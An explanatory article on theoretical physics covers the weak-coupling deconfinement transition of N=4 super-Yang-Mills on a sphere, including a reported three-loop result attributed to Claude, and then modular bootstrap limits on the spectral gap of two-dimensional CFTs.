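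Interactions couple these oscillators in threes and fours. The strength of a three-way coupling comes from integrating the product of three patterns over the sphere. It is zero unless each of the three numbers j is at most the sum of the other two. These integrals have exact formulas, but the formulas contain square roots and signs that depend on whether a pattern twists left or right.

The gluon field also has more components than it has physical vibrations. Aharony and colleagues removed some of the extra components with a condition called Coulomb gauge, then eliminated the auxiliary fields that remained. This left only the physical vibrations but introduced new interactions among four, five and six gluons at a time.

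The next step is to average over all the oscillators while holding the matrix U fixed, which physicists call integrating them out. This leaves the action S for the winding modes, and b follows from three of its coefficients. The mass term m₂² comes from the free theory, the cubic coupling I from two-loop diagrams, and the quartic term A from three-loop diagrams.

### What a loop is

The average over the oscillators is a power series in λ, and each term can be drawn as a Feynman diagram. A line in the diagram stands for an oscillator that carries energy from one moment to another, and a vertex stands for an interaction. Nothing enters or leaves the diagrams for S, so all their lines form closed circuits. The number of loops is the number of independent circuits, which equals the number of lines minus the number of vertices plus one. In flat space, each loop leaves one momentum free, and the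 calculation integrates over all its values. On a sphere, sums over the numbers j replace those integrals. Each additional loop also brings another factor of λ.

The Polyakov loop enters because time is a circle here, so a line can run round it one or more times before it arrives. Each turn multiplies the line's contribution by x^(j+1), where x = e^(−1/(TR)) as before, and attaches a U to one of the line's two colour indices and a U† to the other. To find A, one expands every line in the number of turns and keeps the terms in which two of the four closed colour lines carry a U and the other two carry a U†. The product of the four traces is |tr U|⁴. For I, one keeps the terms with two traces of U and one of U†², or two traces of U† and one of U².

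Pure Yang-Mills theory has three two-loop diagrams. At the transition, where x is 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268, they contribute 6.5, −22.9 and 9.2 to the cubic coupling, in units of 10⁻⁴, for a total of −7.2. The quartic term requires fourteen three-loop diagrams. Aharony and colleagues could not do the sums over j by hand for thirteen of them, so they evaluated those sums on a computer.

### Infinite terms and a cutoff that breaks the symmetry

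In many terms of the form |tr U|⁴, only two of the three loops contain a line that runs around the thermal circle. The factor x^(j+1) makes the sums for those two loops converge quickly. The third sum has no such factor, and its terms fall off only as 1/j, so if it is cut off at j = J, it grows as the logarithm of J. Thirteen of the fourteen diagrams diverge in this way.

The divergences must cancel in the total. Absorbing any that remained would require a new term in the theory with the same dependence on two separate traces, and gauge symmetry does not allow such a term in a theory of gluons alone. Gauge symmetry is the freedom to rotate the colours by a different amount at every point without changing anything physical.

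The cutoff breaks this symmetry. A rotation that varies from place to place mixes finer patterns into a smooth one, so a calculation that discards everything above J treats equivalent descriptions of the same field differently. The infinite parts still cancel, but the finite remainder is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the sum alone.

Gerard 't Hooft had shown in the 1970s how to repair such a calculation by adding terms, called counterterms, that also break the symmetry, with coefficients chosen so that the two violations cancel. Two counterterms matter for b. Aharony and colleagues found that both coefficients are 1/60 by comparing a simpler quantity, the interaction of four gluons in flat space, with its value from dimensional regularisation. That method respects gauge symmetry because it lowers the number of dimensions slightly below four instead of cutting off the sums. It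 would have been the natural choice for the whole calculation, but on a sphere it produces mixtures of sums and integrals that they found too difficult to evaluate. The counterterms moved the three-loop total from −4.5 to −4.3 in units of 10⁻⁴, so leaving them out would have given b the wrong value but the right sign. In another theory the correction could be larger.

Low energies can also make a series in λ unreliable. In infinite flat space, hot gluons of very long wavelength interact so strongly that infinitely many diagrams contribute at order λ³. On a sphere, no gluon has a wavelength much longer than R, so the series is reliable as long as TR is much smaller than 1/λ. This condition holds at the transition when λ is small.

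### A small remainder of large terms

After the infinite parts are removed, seven of the fourteen diagrams are positive and add up to about 7.8, again in units of 10⁻⁴. The other seven are negative and add up to about −12.3. The largest single contribution, −6.6, is larger in magnitude than the total of −4.5. Without it, the sum would be about +2.1, and b would imply a second-order transition.

An omission like this would be noticed, because the divergences would no longer cancel. The cancellation is therefore a powerful test, and Aharony and colleagues made it stricter by pairing each diagram with its share of the counterterms and checking that every pair is finite. The test would still miss a wrong factor in the one diagram without a divergence, which contributes +1.9.

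As another check, they replaced the sharp cutoff in five of the diagrams with one that switches off in two steps. The separate pieces changed, but each diagram together with its counterterms gave the same number as before. They also used their method to calculate the free energy of hot gluons in flat space to two loops, and recovered the established result. They estimated the numerical error of the three-loop sum at less than 0.3. However, they wrote that they had no independent way to verify the final value and that a separate computation would be useful.

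To turn these sums into terms of S, one multiplies them by 1/(TR) ≈ 1.317. The result is

A ≈ −5.7 × 10⁻⁴,  I ≈ −9.4 × 10⁻⁴,  m₂² ≈ 0.481,

and hence b ≈ −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ². The second winding mode lowers b by only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ λ², a third of one per cent. Almost everything depends on A, and no general argument fixes the sign of A.

The size of b also depends on how the colour matrices are normalised. Two common conventions give values of λ that differ by a factor of 2, which changes the coefficient of λ² by a factor of 4 but not its sign. The −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ² that EconoTimes gives as Claude's result for N=4 super-Yang-Mills may therefore be on a different scale.

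### What scalars and fermions add

N=4 super-Yang-Mills has scalars, which are fields without spin, and fermions, which are its matter particles. Scalars interact with gluons and with one another, and fermions interact with both gluons and scalars. Any line in a gluon diagram can be a scalar or a fermion instead, provided that the interactions at its two ends exist.

One of the fourteen gluon diagrams has the shape of a tetrahedron, with four vertices and a line between each pair. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills this shape has eight distinct versions. Three contain no fermions, two have fermions running round one face, and three have fermions running round a circuit of four edges, with gluons or scalars on the remaining edges. Each of the six lines is the sum of two exponentials in time, one rising and one falling, so each version expands into 64 products. Each product must be integrated over the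 interaction times, then sorted by how often each line winds round the thermal circle, and then summed over several numbers j. This shape alone gives 512 products before the sorting. With the other shapes, and with diagrams that have no gluon counterpart, there are thousands of terms.

Sign errors are another risk. Each closed fermion loop contributes a minus sign, and a fermion picks up another each time it winds around the thermal circle. One wrong sign can go unnoticed among thousands of terms, and it matters because the total is again a difference between larger numbers.

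Scalars also weaken the argument that all divergences must cancel. Gauge symmetry rules out a term built from two traces of gluon fields but permits one built from two traces of scalar fields. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills, supersymmetry makes divergences of this scalar type cancel. A cutoff on j breaks both supersymmetry and gauge symmetry, so the counterterms have to restore both.

In flat space, theorists can use a shortcut: they obtain N=4 super-Yang-Mills from a ten-dimensional theory with a single gluon field and a single fermion. The six scalars are the gluon field's components in the six extra directions. Tantary and Du (2026), in *N=2 supersymmetric Yang-Mills thermodynamics from effective field theory*, apply this method to a theory with half as much supersymmetry, which comes from a six-dimensional theory. They need four two-loop diagrams and ten groups of three-loop diagrams. To preserve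 supersymmetry, they lower the number of dimensions only for the momenta and keep all the fields' components. Other physicists had already used the ten-dimensional version to find the free energy of hot N=4 super-Yang-Mills in flat space to order λ², and recent work has added the next term, of order λ^(5/2).

These results involve three loops, like the calculation of b, but they can't replace it. Flat space has no radius and N=4 super-Yang-Mills has no energy scale of its own, so nothing could set a transition temperature, and the theory is deconfined at any temperature above zero. The flat-space calculation also describes only this deconfined plasma, whereas b describes how S changes as U moves away from the confined phase. The shortcut doesn't carry over easily to the sphere either, because the scalars there start at energy 1/R and the gluons at 2/R, with different patterns, and they no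 longer behave as parts of one field.

### What neighbouring theories suggested

The theory closest to N=4 super-Yang-Mills for which anyone had found the order of the transition is the plane-wave matrix model, a theory of matrices that depend only on time. It keeps only six scalar oscillators, three gluon oscillators and some of the fermions in their lowest patterns on the sphere, with energies in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3/2. Without higher patterns, the calculation has no sums over j and no divergences. Hadizadeh, Ramadanovic, Semenoff and Young carried out the three-loop calculation for this model in 2004 and found a first-order transition. That made a negative b plausible in the full theory, but the model omits infinitely many patterns, and their contribution could have either sign.

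The 2005 gluon result supported the same conclusion and agreed with what physicists knew about gluons in infinite space, where the interaction is strong and only computer simulations are available. *Finite temperature Sp(4) lattice gauge theory with matter fields* (2026) gives the present consensus that, in four dimensions, the deconfinement transition of pure Yang-Mills theory is first-order except with two colours. The latent heat grows as N², as expected for a transition that stays abrupt at large N. Since the transition is first-order on both very small and very large spheres, Aharony and colleagues conjectured that it is first-order at every size in between.

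Aharony and colleagues showed that b need not be negative, although it had been in every case physicists had worked out by then. They considered a matrix theory with a scalar field Φ in zero or one dimension of space and with Φ⁴, Φ⁶ and Φ⁸ terms in its energy. The coefficient of Φ⁶ enters b linearly at order λ², so adjusting it can give b either sign, while a large enough Φ⁸ term keeps the theory stable.

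This example has a coefficient that one tunes by hand. In 2006, Papadodimas, Shieh and Van Raamsdonk found an example that needs no tuning, in *A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory*. They also studied gluons, but on the surface of an ordinary sphere, which has one fewer dimension of space. The diagrams have the same shapes as before, and the coefficients are finite without any cutoff or counterterms. They found that b is positive (0.00503 in their units), so the transition is continuous.

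Simulations of the same theory in a large volume indicate a first-order transition when N is large, so the order must change at some critical radius. Interactions are weak on a small sphere, so the radius plays the same role for these gluons as λ does in N=4 super-Yang-Mills. This was a precedent for a transition that is first-order at strong coupling and continuous at weak coupling, but it did not settle the order of the transition in N=4 super-Yang-Mills.

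### What the Hagedorn temperature leaves out

Meanwhile physicists learned a great deal about another property of the same transition, the Hagedorn temperature T_H. In 2004 Spradlin and Volovich calculated its first correction, which comes from interactions between neighbouring letters in a trace. These interactions slightly shift the energies of the colourless states and so change the exponential growth in the number of states. The correction raises T_H by the fraction λ/(8π²), or about 0.13 per cent at λ = 0.1.

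Harmark and Wilhelm went much further from 2017 onward by using integrability. At infinite N, N=4 super-Yang-Mills has infinitely many hidden conserved quantities, which restrict its energies so tightly that a closed set of equations can replace the Feynman diagrams. They derived such equations for the Hagedorn temperature at any λ, then solved them as a series at small λ and numerically from small to large λ. At large λ, the result approaches the Hagedorn temperature of strings in flat space.

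Even an exact formula for T_H doesn't determine the order of the transition, because the confined phase becomes unstable at T_H for either sign of b.

Even a complete and exact list of the energies that integrability gives at infinite N would not determine b, because b has no effect on them. In the confined phase the Polyakov loop fluctuates around zero by an amount of order 1/(N√m²). The quadratic term N²m²|u₁|² is then of order 1 and affects the sum over colourless states. The quartic term N²b|u₁|⁴ is of order b/(N²m⁴), which vanishes as N goes to infinity. In string terms, the energies at infinite N are those of single strings that never meet, while b measures an effect of strings joining and splitting.

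### Why nobody finished it sooner

Aharony and colleagues, who came closest to finishing the calculation, described their gluon calculation as "straightforward in principle" but lengthy, and its result as the outcome of "a laborious calculation". They thanked everybody who had encouraged them to go through with it in their acknowledgements. They saw no obstacle in principle to the calculation in N=4 super-Yang-Mills and named it as their next goal. They wanted to find out whether the transition at weak coupling matches the one at strong coupling.

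The next result of this kind was for gluons on an ordinary sphere, by two of the five researchers and a new collaborator. That calculation involved only one kind of field and needed no counterterms, but the three-loop expressions were still very complicated. The calculation for N=4 super-Yang-Mills has far more terms, and a partial result is no use because the sign is unreliable if even one diagram is missing.

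Lack of incentive may have contributed, though this is an inference from the circumstances, not a reason Aharony and colleagues gave. All the work would determine only the sign of a single number. A theorist who trusted the plane-wave matrix model could guess that sign in advance, and a long calculation that confirms a guess is hard to justify to a student who needs a thesis. The second-order result of 2006 gave reason to doubt that guess, which strengthened the case for doing the calculation but did not reduce the work.

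## What Claude found: the transition is abrupt at weak coupling too

Claude completed the calculation for N=4 super-Yang-Mills and found that the quartic coefficient is negative. EconoTimes gives the value from the preprint:

b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ².

The deconfinement transition at small λ is therefore first-order, like the Hawking–Page transition at large λ. It happens in a single step, slightly below the Hagedorn temperature. The intermediate phase and unfamiliar stable black hole that a positive b would have produced do not occur. Anthropic summarizes the result by saying that the sudden transition persists where spacetime has no definite shape.

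### How firm the sign is

The order of the transition depends only on the sign of b, which is less sensitive than its value to the choices made in a calculation. A different normalisation of the colour matrices rescales b but leaves it negative. Including the second winding mode u₂ can only lower b, so a calculation that omitted u₂ and found a negative b would still have the right sign.

The choice of regulator, which keeps the divergent sums finite, should not matter either. Once the counterterms have restored the symmetries, changing the regulator can only shift the definition of λ by an amount of order λ², which affects b only at order λ³. Every correct method must therefore give the same coefficient of λ², so physicists can compare two calculations digit by digit.

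The coefficient looks small, but most of that comes from the usual factors of π in loop diagrams. The first correction to the Hagedorn temperature has the natural size λ/(8π²). In terms of the same combination,

b ≈ −9.2 (λ/8π²)².

So the value is not suspiciously close to zero. But Elia writes that Claude had to evaluate thousands of terms, and missing one diagram can reverse the sign of the total.

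EconoTimes reports that a physicist checked several known cases and that another Claude calculation reached the same result by a different method. The earlier literature offers two obvious cases to compare against. Without the scalars and fermions, the remaining diagrams must reproduce Aharony and colleagues' value for pure Yang-Mills theory, −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² in their convention. Here x must be 0.268, its value at the gluon theory's transition, instead of 0.072. If only the lowest patterns on the sphere are kept, the result must agree with the plane-wave matrix model.

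Each of these comparisons would test a different part of the work. The gluon theory has divergences and needs counterterms, but it has no fermions and so can't reveal a wrong fermion sign. The plane-wave model has fermions and scalars but no divergences. Neither tests the fine patterns of fermions and scalars, where the counterterms also have to restore supersymmetry. The second calculation is the more valuable check for that part, because two different methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong number unless both start from the same mistake in the set-up.

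### Heating the sphere at λ = 0.1

With a value for b, the effective action

S = N²(m²|u₁|² + b|u₁|⁴)

gives the details of the transition. As before, m² = K(T_H − T) with K ≈ 10.4R. The figures below assume that the λ in Claude's result is the g²N used so far. In the other common convention the first three rows would change by a factor of 4, and the last two would stay the same.

| Property of the transition | In terms of b | With Claude's value | At λ = 0.1 |
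|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below T_H | \|b\|/(4K) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ λ²/R | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷/R |
| Temperature range in which both phases can exist | \|b\|/(2K) | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ λ²/R | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷/R |
| Height of the barrier in S | N²\|b\|/64 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ λ²N² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ N² |
| Size of the Polyakov loop after the jump | no b at leading order | ½ | about 0.50 |
| Latent heat | no b at leading order | 3N²/(8R) | about 0.375 N²/R |

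At λ = 0.1 the transition lies below the Hagedorn temperature, T_H, by about one part in a million. If T_H were the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, the gap would be about 0.0004 kelvin. The transition lies below T_H because of the negative sign. Ekhammar (2023), in a paper on the Hagedorn temperature of N=4 super-Yang-Mills, notes that the deconfinement temperature of a gauge theory is often below the Hagedorn temperature, depending on the circumstances. According to Claude's result, this theory is one of those cases at small λ.

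The interaction also raises the Hagedorn temperature, by much more than the gap between it and the transition. At λ = 0.1, the Hagedorn temperature rises from 0.3797/R to about 0.3801/R. The transition in the interacting theory therefore happens at a higher temperature than in the free theory, even though it is below the interacting theory's Hagedorn temperature. The transition temperature to order λ² is T_H to that order, which Harmark and Wilhelm's equations supply, minus the gap, which b determines.

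At infinite N, fluctuations cannot carry the system over the barrier, so the glueball gas survives slow heating up to T_H, and the plasma survives cooling down to T_H − |b|/(2K). The resulting hysteresis loop has a width of about two millionths of the temperature.

In equilibrium the Polyakov loop jumps from 0 to approximately ½ at the transition. Since |u₁| = e^(−F_q/T), the free energy of adding a single quark falls from infinity to T ln 2, or about 0.26/R. The jump does not end exactly at ½. Beyond that point S contains an additional term of approximately

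(4/3)N²(|u₁| − ½)³,

which rises so gently at first that the minimum lies slightly past ½. For Claude's value of b the excess is √|b|/4, or about 0.0096λ, which is 0.001 at λ = 0.1. The second winding mode shifts the end point by another amount proportional to λ, which depends on the cubic coupling I.

### A large latent heat behind a low barrier

The latent heat does not depend on b at leading order, because it follows from how fast m² changes with temperature:

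latent heat = N²KT²|u₁|², with |u₁| = ½.

The latent heat therefore stays close to 3N²/(8R) as λ goes to zero, while the barrier and the range of hysteresis shrink as λ². This is unusual, because a first-order transition that is close to becoming continuous normally has a small latent heat. Here the free theory already absorbs the full amount of heat at a single temperature, and the interaction only determines how the system passes from one phase to the other.

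A positive b of the same size would have been hard to distinguish from this by measuring temperature. The sphere would have absorbed the same energy over a temperature range of b/(2K), which at λ = 0.1 is again about two millionths of the temperature. On an ordinary graph of energy against temperature, both cases would look like a vertical step. They differ in whether two phases compete near the step, which a rough calculation of the energy at a few temperatures would not have revealed.

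The difference is clearest for a sphere that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. One then fixes the energy E and asks what temperature the system has. Between the two phases, for energies from nearly zero to 3N²/(8R), there is one state for each energy, with

E = 3N²|u₁|²/(2R) and T = T_H + 2b|u₁|²/K.

With a positive b the temperature would rise with the energy, but with the negative b that Claude found it falls. The heat capacity is

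C = 3KN²/(4Rb) ≈ −5,300 N²/λ²,

which at λ = 0.1 is about −530,000 N². The number is so large because an enormous amount of energy changes the temperature only slightly. In contact with a heat bath these states form the top of the barrier, but in isolation the system can settle into them, since no other phase can take up or supply the energy.

At large λ, the small black hole forms the barrier. Its free energy divided by the temperature is 0.098N² at the Hawking–Page transition, more than 400,000 times the barrier height at λ = 0.1. The latent heat is only four times as large as at λ = 0.1.

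### How large N has to be

A barrier this low has consequences for any theory with a finite number of colours. Fluctuations cross the barrier easily unless its height in S is well above 1. That requires N to be much larger than

8/√|b| ≈ 208/λ,

which is about 2,080 at λ = 0.1. At the Hawking–Page transition, the barrier reaches a height of 1 when N is only about 3.2. A weakly coupled theory with a hundred colours would therefore have no visible hysteresis at λ = 0.1. It would pass back and forth between glueballs and plasma, and its average energy would rise smoothly.

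This does not weaken the result, which concerns infinite N, where the transition is sharp. But the order of the limits matters. N has to go to infinity first, at fixed λ, and λ can then be as small as one likes. If λ instead shrinks as N goes to infinity, so that λN stays well below 208, the barrier never forms and the system behaves like the free theory.

The sign of b would also be difficult to confirm by simulating the gauge theory at small λ. A simulation with a few dozen colours would show no barrier if b were negative and no clear intermediate phase if b were positive. The three-loop calculation avoids this problem by computing b directly from the diagrams.

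### Where the result holds

The calculation gives the first non-zero term of b. With the next term, b has the form

b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ²(1 + cλ + …),

where c is a number that would require four-loop diagrams. Whatever c is, the bracket is close to 1 when λ is small enough. The transition is therefore first-order for every λ from just above zero up to some limit. The leading term does not say where the limit lies. If c were of the size of 1/(8π²), the sign would be safe well beyond λ = 1, but a larger coefficient is possible.

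The result holds for a sphere of any radius R. N=4 super-Yang-Mills has no length scale of its own, so changing R rescales all temperatures and leaves the order of the transition unchanged. On a closed space of another shape, the fields oscillate in different patterns with different energies, so b would have to be recalculated. It would also have to be recalculated if states with rotation or charge were given extra statistical weight, because the sum over states here weights them only by energy.

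As Elia points out, the transition could still change character at intermediate interaction strengths, even though the weak-coupling result agrees with the black hole result at large λ. A positive b would have required at least one switch between a continuous and a first-order transition, whereas a negative b requires none. If the transition did become continuous at some intermediate strength, it would have to switch back to first-order before large λ. The simplest possibility is that it stays first-order throughout, but this remains a conjecture.

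The confined phase stays stable up to the Hagedorn temperature T_H, so a continuous transition out of it can occur only at T_H. An abrupt transition occurs at a lower temperature. If the transition changed from abrupt to continuous at some λ, the gap between the transition temperature and T_H would have to close there. The gap is zero at λ = 0 and initially grows as 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ λ²/R. At λ = 10,000 it is larger than the transition temperature.

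The large-λ formulas cannot be relied on to show how the gap behaves at intermediate λ. Extended downward, they give equal values for the two temperatures at λ of about 300, but the AdS radius there is only about four string lengths. Corrections to both formulas are then no longer negligible, so the formulas do not establish that the temperatures meet. The small-λ formula cannot be extended up to that point either, because it would give a negative transition temperature by λ = 110.

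Harmark and Wilhelm's equations already give the Hagedorn temperature in this range. The curve for the transition temperature is still missing, because that temperature also depends on the free energy of the plasma, which the energies known from integrability do not determine.

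## The second problem: how much the modular bootstrap can rule out

Claude's second result concerns how high the lowest non-trivial level of a two-dimensional CFT can lie for a given central charge c. The answer has to hold for every CFT with that central charge, including those nobody has constructed.

### Where black holes begin

*A Universal Inequality for CFT and Quantum Gravity* (Hellerman, 2009) explains what the levels mean for gravity. Some levels, called primaries, correspond to a massive object at rest in AdS space. The others correspond to the same object in motion, or to the object with ripples on the boundary of the space. The lowest primary above the vacuum, Δ₁, therefore corresponds to the lightest object in that universe, whose mass is about Δ₁/L.

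In three dimensions the horizon of a black hole is a circle, and its radius is

r = L√(12Δ/c − 1).

The horizon's radius shrinks to zero at Δ = c/12, so black holes begin there. Since c = 3L/2G, the lightest black hole has a mass of 1/(8G), whatever the curvature radius L. A lighter object has no horizon and only turns the space around it into a cone.

If Δ₁ could never exceed c/12 at large c, every consistent theory would contain something no heavier than the lightest black holes. Many physicists expected c/12 to be the true limit, because general relativity in three-dimensional AdS space always has these black hole solutions. A theory that reached the limit would be "pure" gravity, containing only black holes and boundary ripples.

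In *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*, Perlmutter (2026) doubts this reasoning because some highly structured CFTs may have no dual that resembles ordinary gravity, and an argument from black holes would not apply to them. He points to theories made of c free fields, where a gravity-like calculation gives a lowest level of about c/17. That value is correct for a typical theory, but the best proven upper limit for all of them is about c/9.8. Geometry might likewise describe typical theories but not extreme ones, so a reliable limit has to come from the CFT alone.

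### A symmetry between hot and cold

The modular bootstrap starts from the sum over states at temperature T. On the torus, the circle of space has length 2π and the circle of imaginary time has length 1/T. Let β be the length of the time circle divided by that of the space circle, so that β = 1/(2πT). The sum over states is then

Z(β) = Σ e^(−2πβ(Δ − c/12)),

with one term for each state.

Nothing in the geometry of a torus marks one circle as time and the other as space. Exchanging them turns β into 1/β, and a theory that looks the same at every scale depends only on this ratio. Hence

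Z(β) = Z(1/β).

So the hot theory and the cold theory have the same sum over states. In the dual spacetime, the exchange swaps AdS space filled with hot gas for a black hole. The two have equal free energies at β = 1, where the Hawking–Page transition of three-dimensional gravity occurs.

A general torus also has a twist, because one can rotate the space circle before joining the ends of the time circle. The full sum over states depends on this twist and on the spin of each level. Exchanging the circles leaves the sum unchanged, and so does adding a full turn to the twist, because every spin is a whole number. These two operations generate the modular group. The spinless version of the method sets the twist to zero, which leaves β as the only variable and the exchange as the only symmetry. This discards information, so the resulting limit may be weaker than necessary, but it is still valid.

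The symmetry strongly constrains the levels. At low temperature the vacuum dominates the sum, and Z is close to e^(2πβc/12). By the symmetry, Z must be close to e^(2πc/(12β)) at high temperature, which is possible only if the number of levels grows roughly as e^(2π√(cΔ/3)). This is Cardy's formula, and its logarithm agrees with the entropy of large black holes. Hellerman objected that examining finitely many levels could never refute the formula, because it does not specify the energy at which it starts to hold. He looked instead for a condition on the first level, and found one at β = 1.

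### How a test functional gives an upper limit

Since Z stays the same when ln β changes sign, its first, third and all other odd derivatives with respect to ln β vanish at β = 1. Write x = 2π(Δ − c/12) for each state. The first and third derivatives give

Σ x e^(−x) = 0 and Σ x(x² − 3x + 1) e^(−x) = 0.

For the vacuum, x has the value x₀ = −πc/6. Multiplying the first equation by x₀² − 3x₀ + 1 and subtracting it from the other gives

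Σ x(x − x₀)(x + x₀ − 3) e^(−x) = 0.

The vacuum drops out of this sum because x − x₀ is zero for it. For any state with x greater than 3 − x₀, all the factors are positive. If every state above the vacuum were that high, the sum would be positive, but it has to be zero. At least one state must therefore have x no greater than 3 − x₀, which means

Δ ≤ c/6 + 3/(2π) ≈ c/6 + 0.477.

The vacuum has energy −c/12, and the limit means that the next state's energy can be at most about c/12.

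The combination of derivatives used here is a test functional, a rule that turns a function of β into a number and acts on sums term by term. Applied to Z(β) − Z(1/β), it gives a number f(Δ) for each level and zero for the whole theory. If f is positive for every Δ above some value Δ\* and is not negative for the vacuum, the theory must have a non-trivial level at or below Δ\*. Each such functional therefore gives an upper limit on the lowest non-trivial level, and the spinless bound is the lowest limit that any of them can give.

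### Hellerman's bound, with c = 12

For c = 12, the vacuum has x₀ = −2π ≈ −6.28, so some other state must have x ≤ 9.28, which means Δ ≤ 2.477. This bound doesn't constrain real objects, because every two-dimensional CFT has states at Δ = 2 that satisfy it and are only ripples on the boundary of empty space. The simple argument gives information about real objects only when c is below about 9.1.

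Hellerman therefore removed the ripples from the sum. Every primary above the vacuum comes with the same set of them, so they contribute a common factor whose behaviour under the exchange is known exactly. Without this factor, the sum over states becomes

Ẑ(β) = √β [ e^(2πβ(c−1)/12) (1 − e^(−2πβ))² + Σ e^(−2πβ(Δ − (c−1)/12)) ],

where the sum now runs only over primaries above the vacuum. The symmetry Ẑ(β) = Ẑ(1/β) still holds. The squared factor in the vacuum term is there because the simplest ripples set an object in motion, and empty AdS space contains nothing to move.

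The first and third derivatives at β = 1 now lead to a cubic equation for the limit. Its largest solution is always below

c/6 + 0.4737.

For c = 12, the lowest primary can therefore have Δ no higher than 2.474. This bound is only slightly lower than 2.477, but it now applies to a real object. Black holes begin at Δ = 1 for this c, so the lightest object could be almost two and a half times as heavy as the lightest black hole. As c grows, this ratio approaches two and the limiting mass approaches 1/(4G).

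The proof assumes that the levels are discrete, that each occurs a positive number of times, that c is greater than 1 and that the theory has no conserved currents except those of energy and momentum. It assumes nothing about gravity, strings or supersymmetry.

Hellerman did not know whether c/6 was the best possible limit. In every known example of the duality, infinitely many primaries lie below this limit as c goes to infinity, which suggested that it could be improved. It has been improved for small c, where *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap* (Thaler, 2026) cites a limit of c/6 + 1/3 from Collier, Lin and Yin for c between 1 and 4.

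The spinless method also cannot lower its bound below (c − 1)/12. *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* (2026) derives this limit from the theory of one free field, which has c = 1. Raising all of that theory's levels by (c − 1)/12 gives a list that satisfies the symmetry for central charge c. The list has no vacuum and so does not describe a real theory, but every functional must still give zero when applied to it. A functional that was positive from some level below (c − 1)/12 upwards would give a positive number, so no such functional exists. At large c, the spinless bound must therefore lie between c/12 and c/6.

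### Thousands of derivatives

Higher derivatives give more conditions and so allow better functionals. With the first P odd derivatives, f(Δ) is a polynomial of degree 2P − 1 times a positive factor, and a computer can search for the coefficients that give the lowest limit. For c = 12, *Fast Conformal Bootstrap and Constraints on 3d Gravity* (Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini, 2019) obtained a limit of about 2.13 with P = 6. With P = 2,000, the limit was within 10⁻³⁰ of 2.

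Large c is much harder because the limit converges more slowly as P increases. Earlier searches used at most 92 odd derivatives and could not go beyond a central charge of about 150. They gave limits as low as c/8.2, and the denominator was still changing with c.

The new method relied on a pattern in the best functionals. Each one crosses zero at the limit Δ₁ and then touches zero without crossing it at P/2 − 1 higher levels. These P/2 levels and the vacuum satisfy the first P derivative conditions by themselves. The unknowns are the position of each level and the number of times it occurs, so there are P equations in P unknowns. Newton's method can solve them by improving an initial guess step by step.

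A poor starting guess does not lead to a solution, but the list of levels has nearly the same shape for every large P. The team therefore solved the equations for a small P and stretched the result to get a starting guess for a larger one. They could then build the functional from the solution and check directly that it was positive where it had to be, so the limits do not depend on the assumed pattern. A calculation with about 5,000 derivatives took several hours on a laptop. They estimated that the standard method would have needed at least ten million processor-hours.

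At c = 1,800, the highest value they reached, they obtained a strict limit of c/8.956, or about 201. To estimate what happens as c goes to infinity, they fitted formulas to their results for c between 300 and 700. The best fit was

Δ₁ ≤ c/9.08 + 0.439 ln c − 0.896.

Its prediction at c = 1,800 differed from the computed value by about two parts in 100,000. Two other formulas without the logarithm fitted less well and gave c/9.01 and c/9.04. The team summarised the result as about c/9.1.

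### A functional written down exactly

A computer search gives a limit for one value of c at a time, but a functional written as a formula could cover all of them. Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli found such a formula in *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) by translating the torus problem into one that already had an exact solution.

A torus can be made by joining two copies of a plane along two cuts. The relative positions of the cuts' four endpoints determine the shape of the torus. Without a twist, the four points lie on a line. The sum over states then becomes a correlation function, which measures how operators placed at these points depend on one another. A number z between 0 and 1 describes the spacing of the points. Exchanging the two circles of the torus turns z into 1 − z.

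Mazáč had found the best functional for four identical operators on a line in 2016. If each operator has dimension D, the lowest non-trivial level in that problem is at most 2D + 1. The translation from the torus gives D = c/8 and doubles every level, so the corresponding limit is

Δ₁ ≤ c/8 + 1/2.

The two problems differ slightly because a single level on the torus corresponds to a whole series of levels on the line. The functional gives zero for the vacuum on the line, but on the torus the rest of the vacuum's series usually contributes something. For c above 12 this contribution is positive, so the limit holds but is not the best possible. At c = 4 and c = 12 the contributions cancel, so the limits there, 1 and 2 respectively, are exact. The limit at c = 12 explains why the computer result was 2 to within 10⁻³⁰.

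At large c, a positive result for the vacuum means that there is room for improvement. Hartman and colleagues added a multiple of a second known functional, chosen so that the vacuum gives exactly zero. In this limit, whether the functional is positive or negative for a level depends only on the shape of one particular torus, a different one for each value of Δ/c. For the vacuum, that torus has β ≈ 0.641. The functional changes sign when the two circles are exchanged. If it is zero at β ≈ 0.641, it must therefore also be zero at 1/0.641 ≈ 1.559. The level that belongs to this second shape is

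Δ = (1 + 0.641²)c/12 ≈ c/8.503,

and above it the functional is never negative. This proved that the lowest primary lies no higher than about c/8.503 as c goes to infinity.

The table compares the results. The ratios hold for very large c, except for the computed limit, whose ratio is for c = 1,800.

| Limit on the lowest primary | Value at c = 1,800 | Relative to the lightest black hole | How obtained |
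|---|---|---|---|
| c/6 + 0.474 | 300.5 | 2.00 | Hellerman, two derivatives |
| c/8 + 1/2 | 225.5 | 1.50 | Hartman and colleagues, functional from the four-point problem |
| c/8.503 | 211.7 (leading term only) | 1.41 | Hartman and colleagues, two functionals combined |
| c/8.956 | 201.0 | 1.34 | Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues, computed at c = 1,800 |
| c/9.08 + 0.439 ln c − 0.896 | 200.6 | 1.32 | Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues, extrapolated |
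| (c − 1)/12 | 149.9 | 1.00 | floor of the spinless method |

### Packing spheres in 24 dimensions

The formula for the functional also revealed a link with the old geometrical problem of how densely equal spheres can fill a space of d dimensions. On a plane, the densest arrangement of discs is a honeycomb pattern. In three dimensions, it is the way grocers stack oranges, as Kepler conjectured and Thomas Hales proved in 1998.

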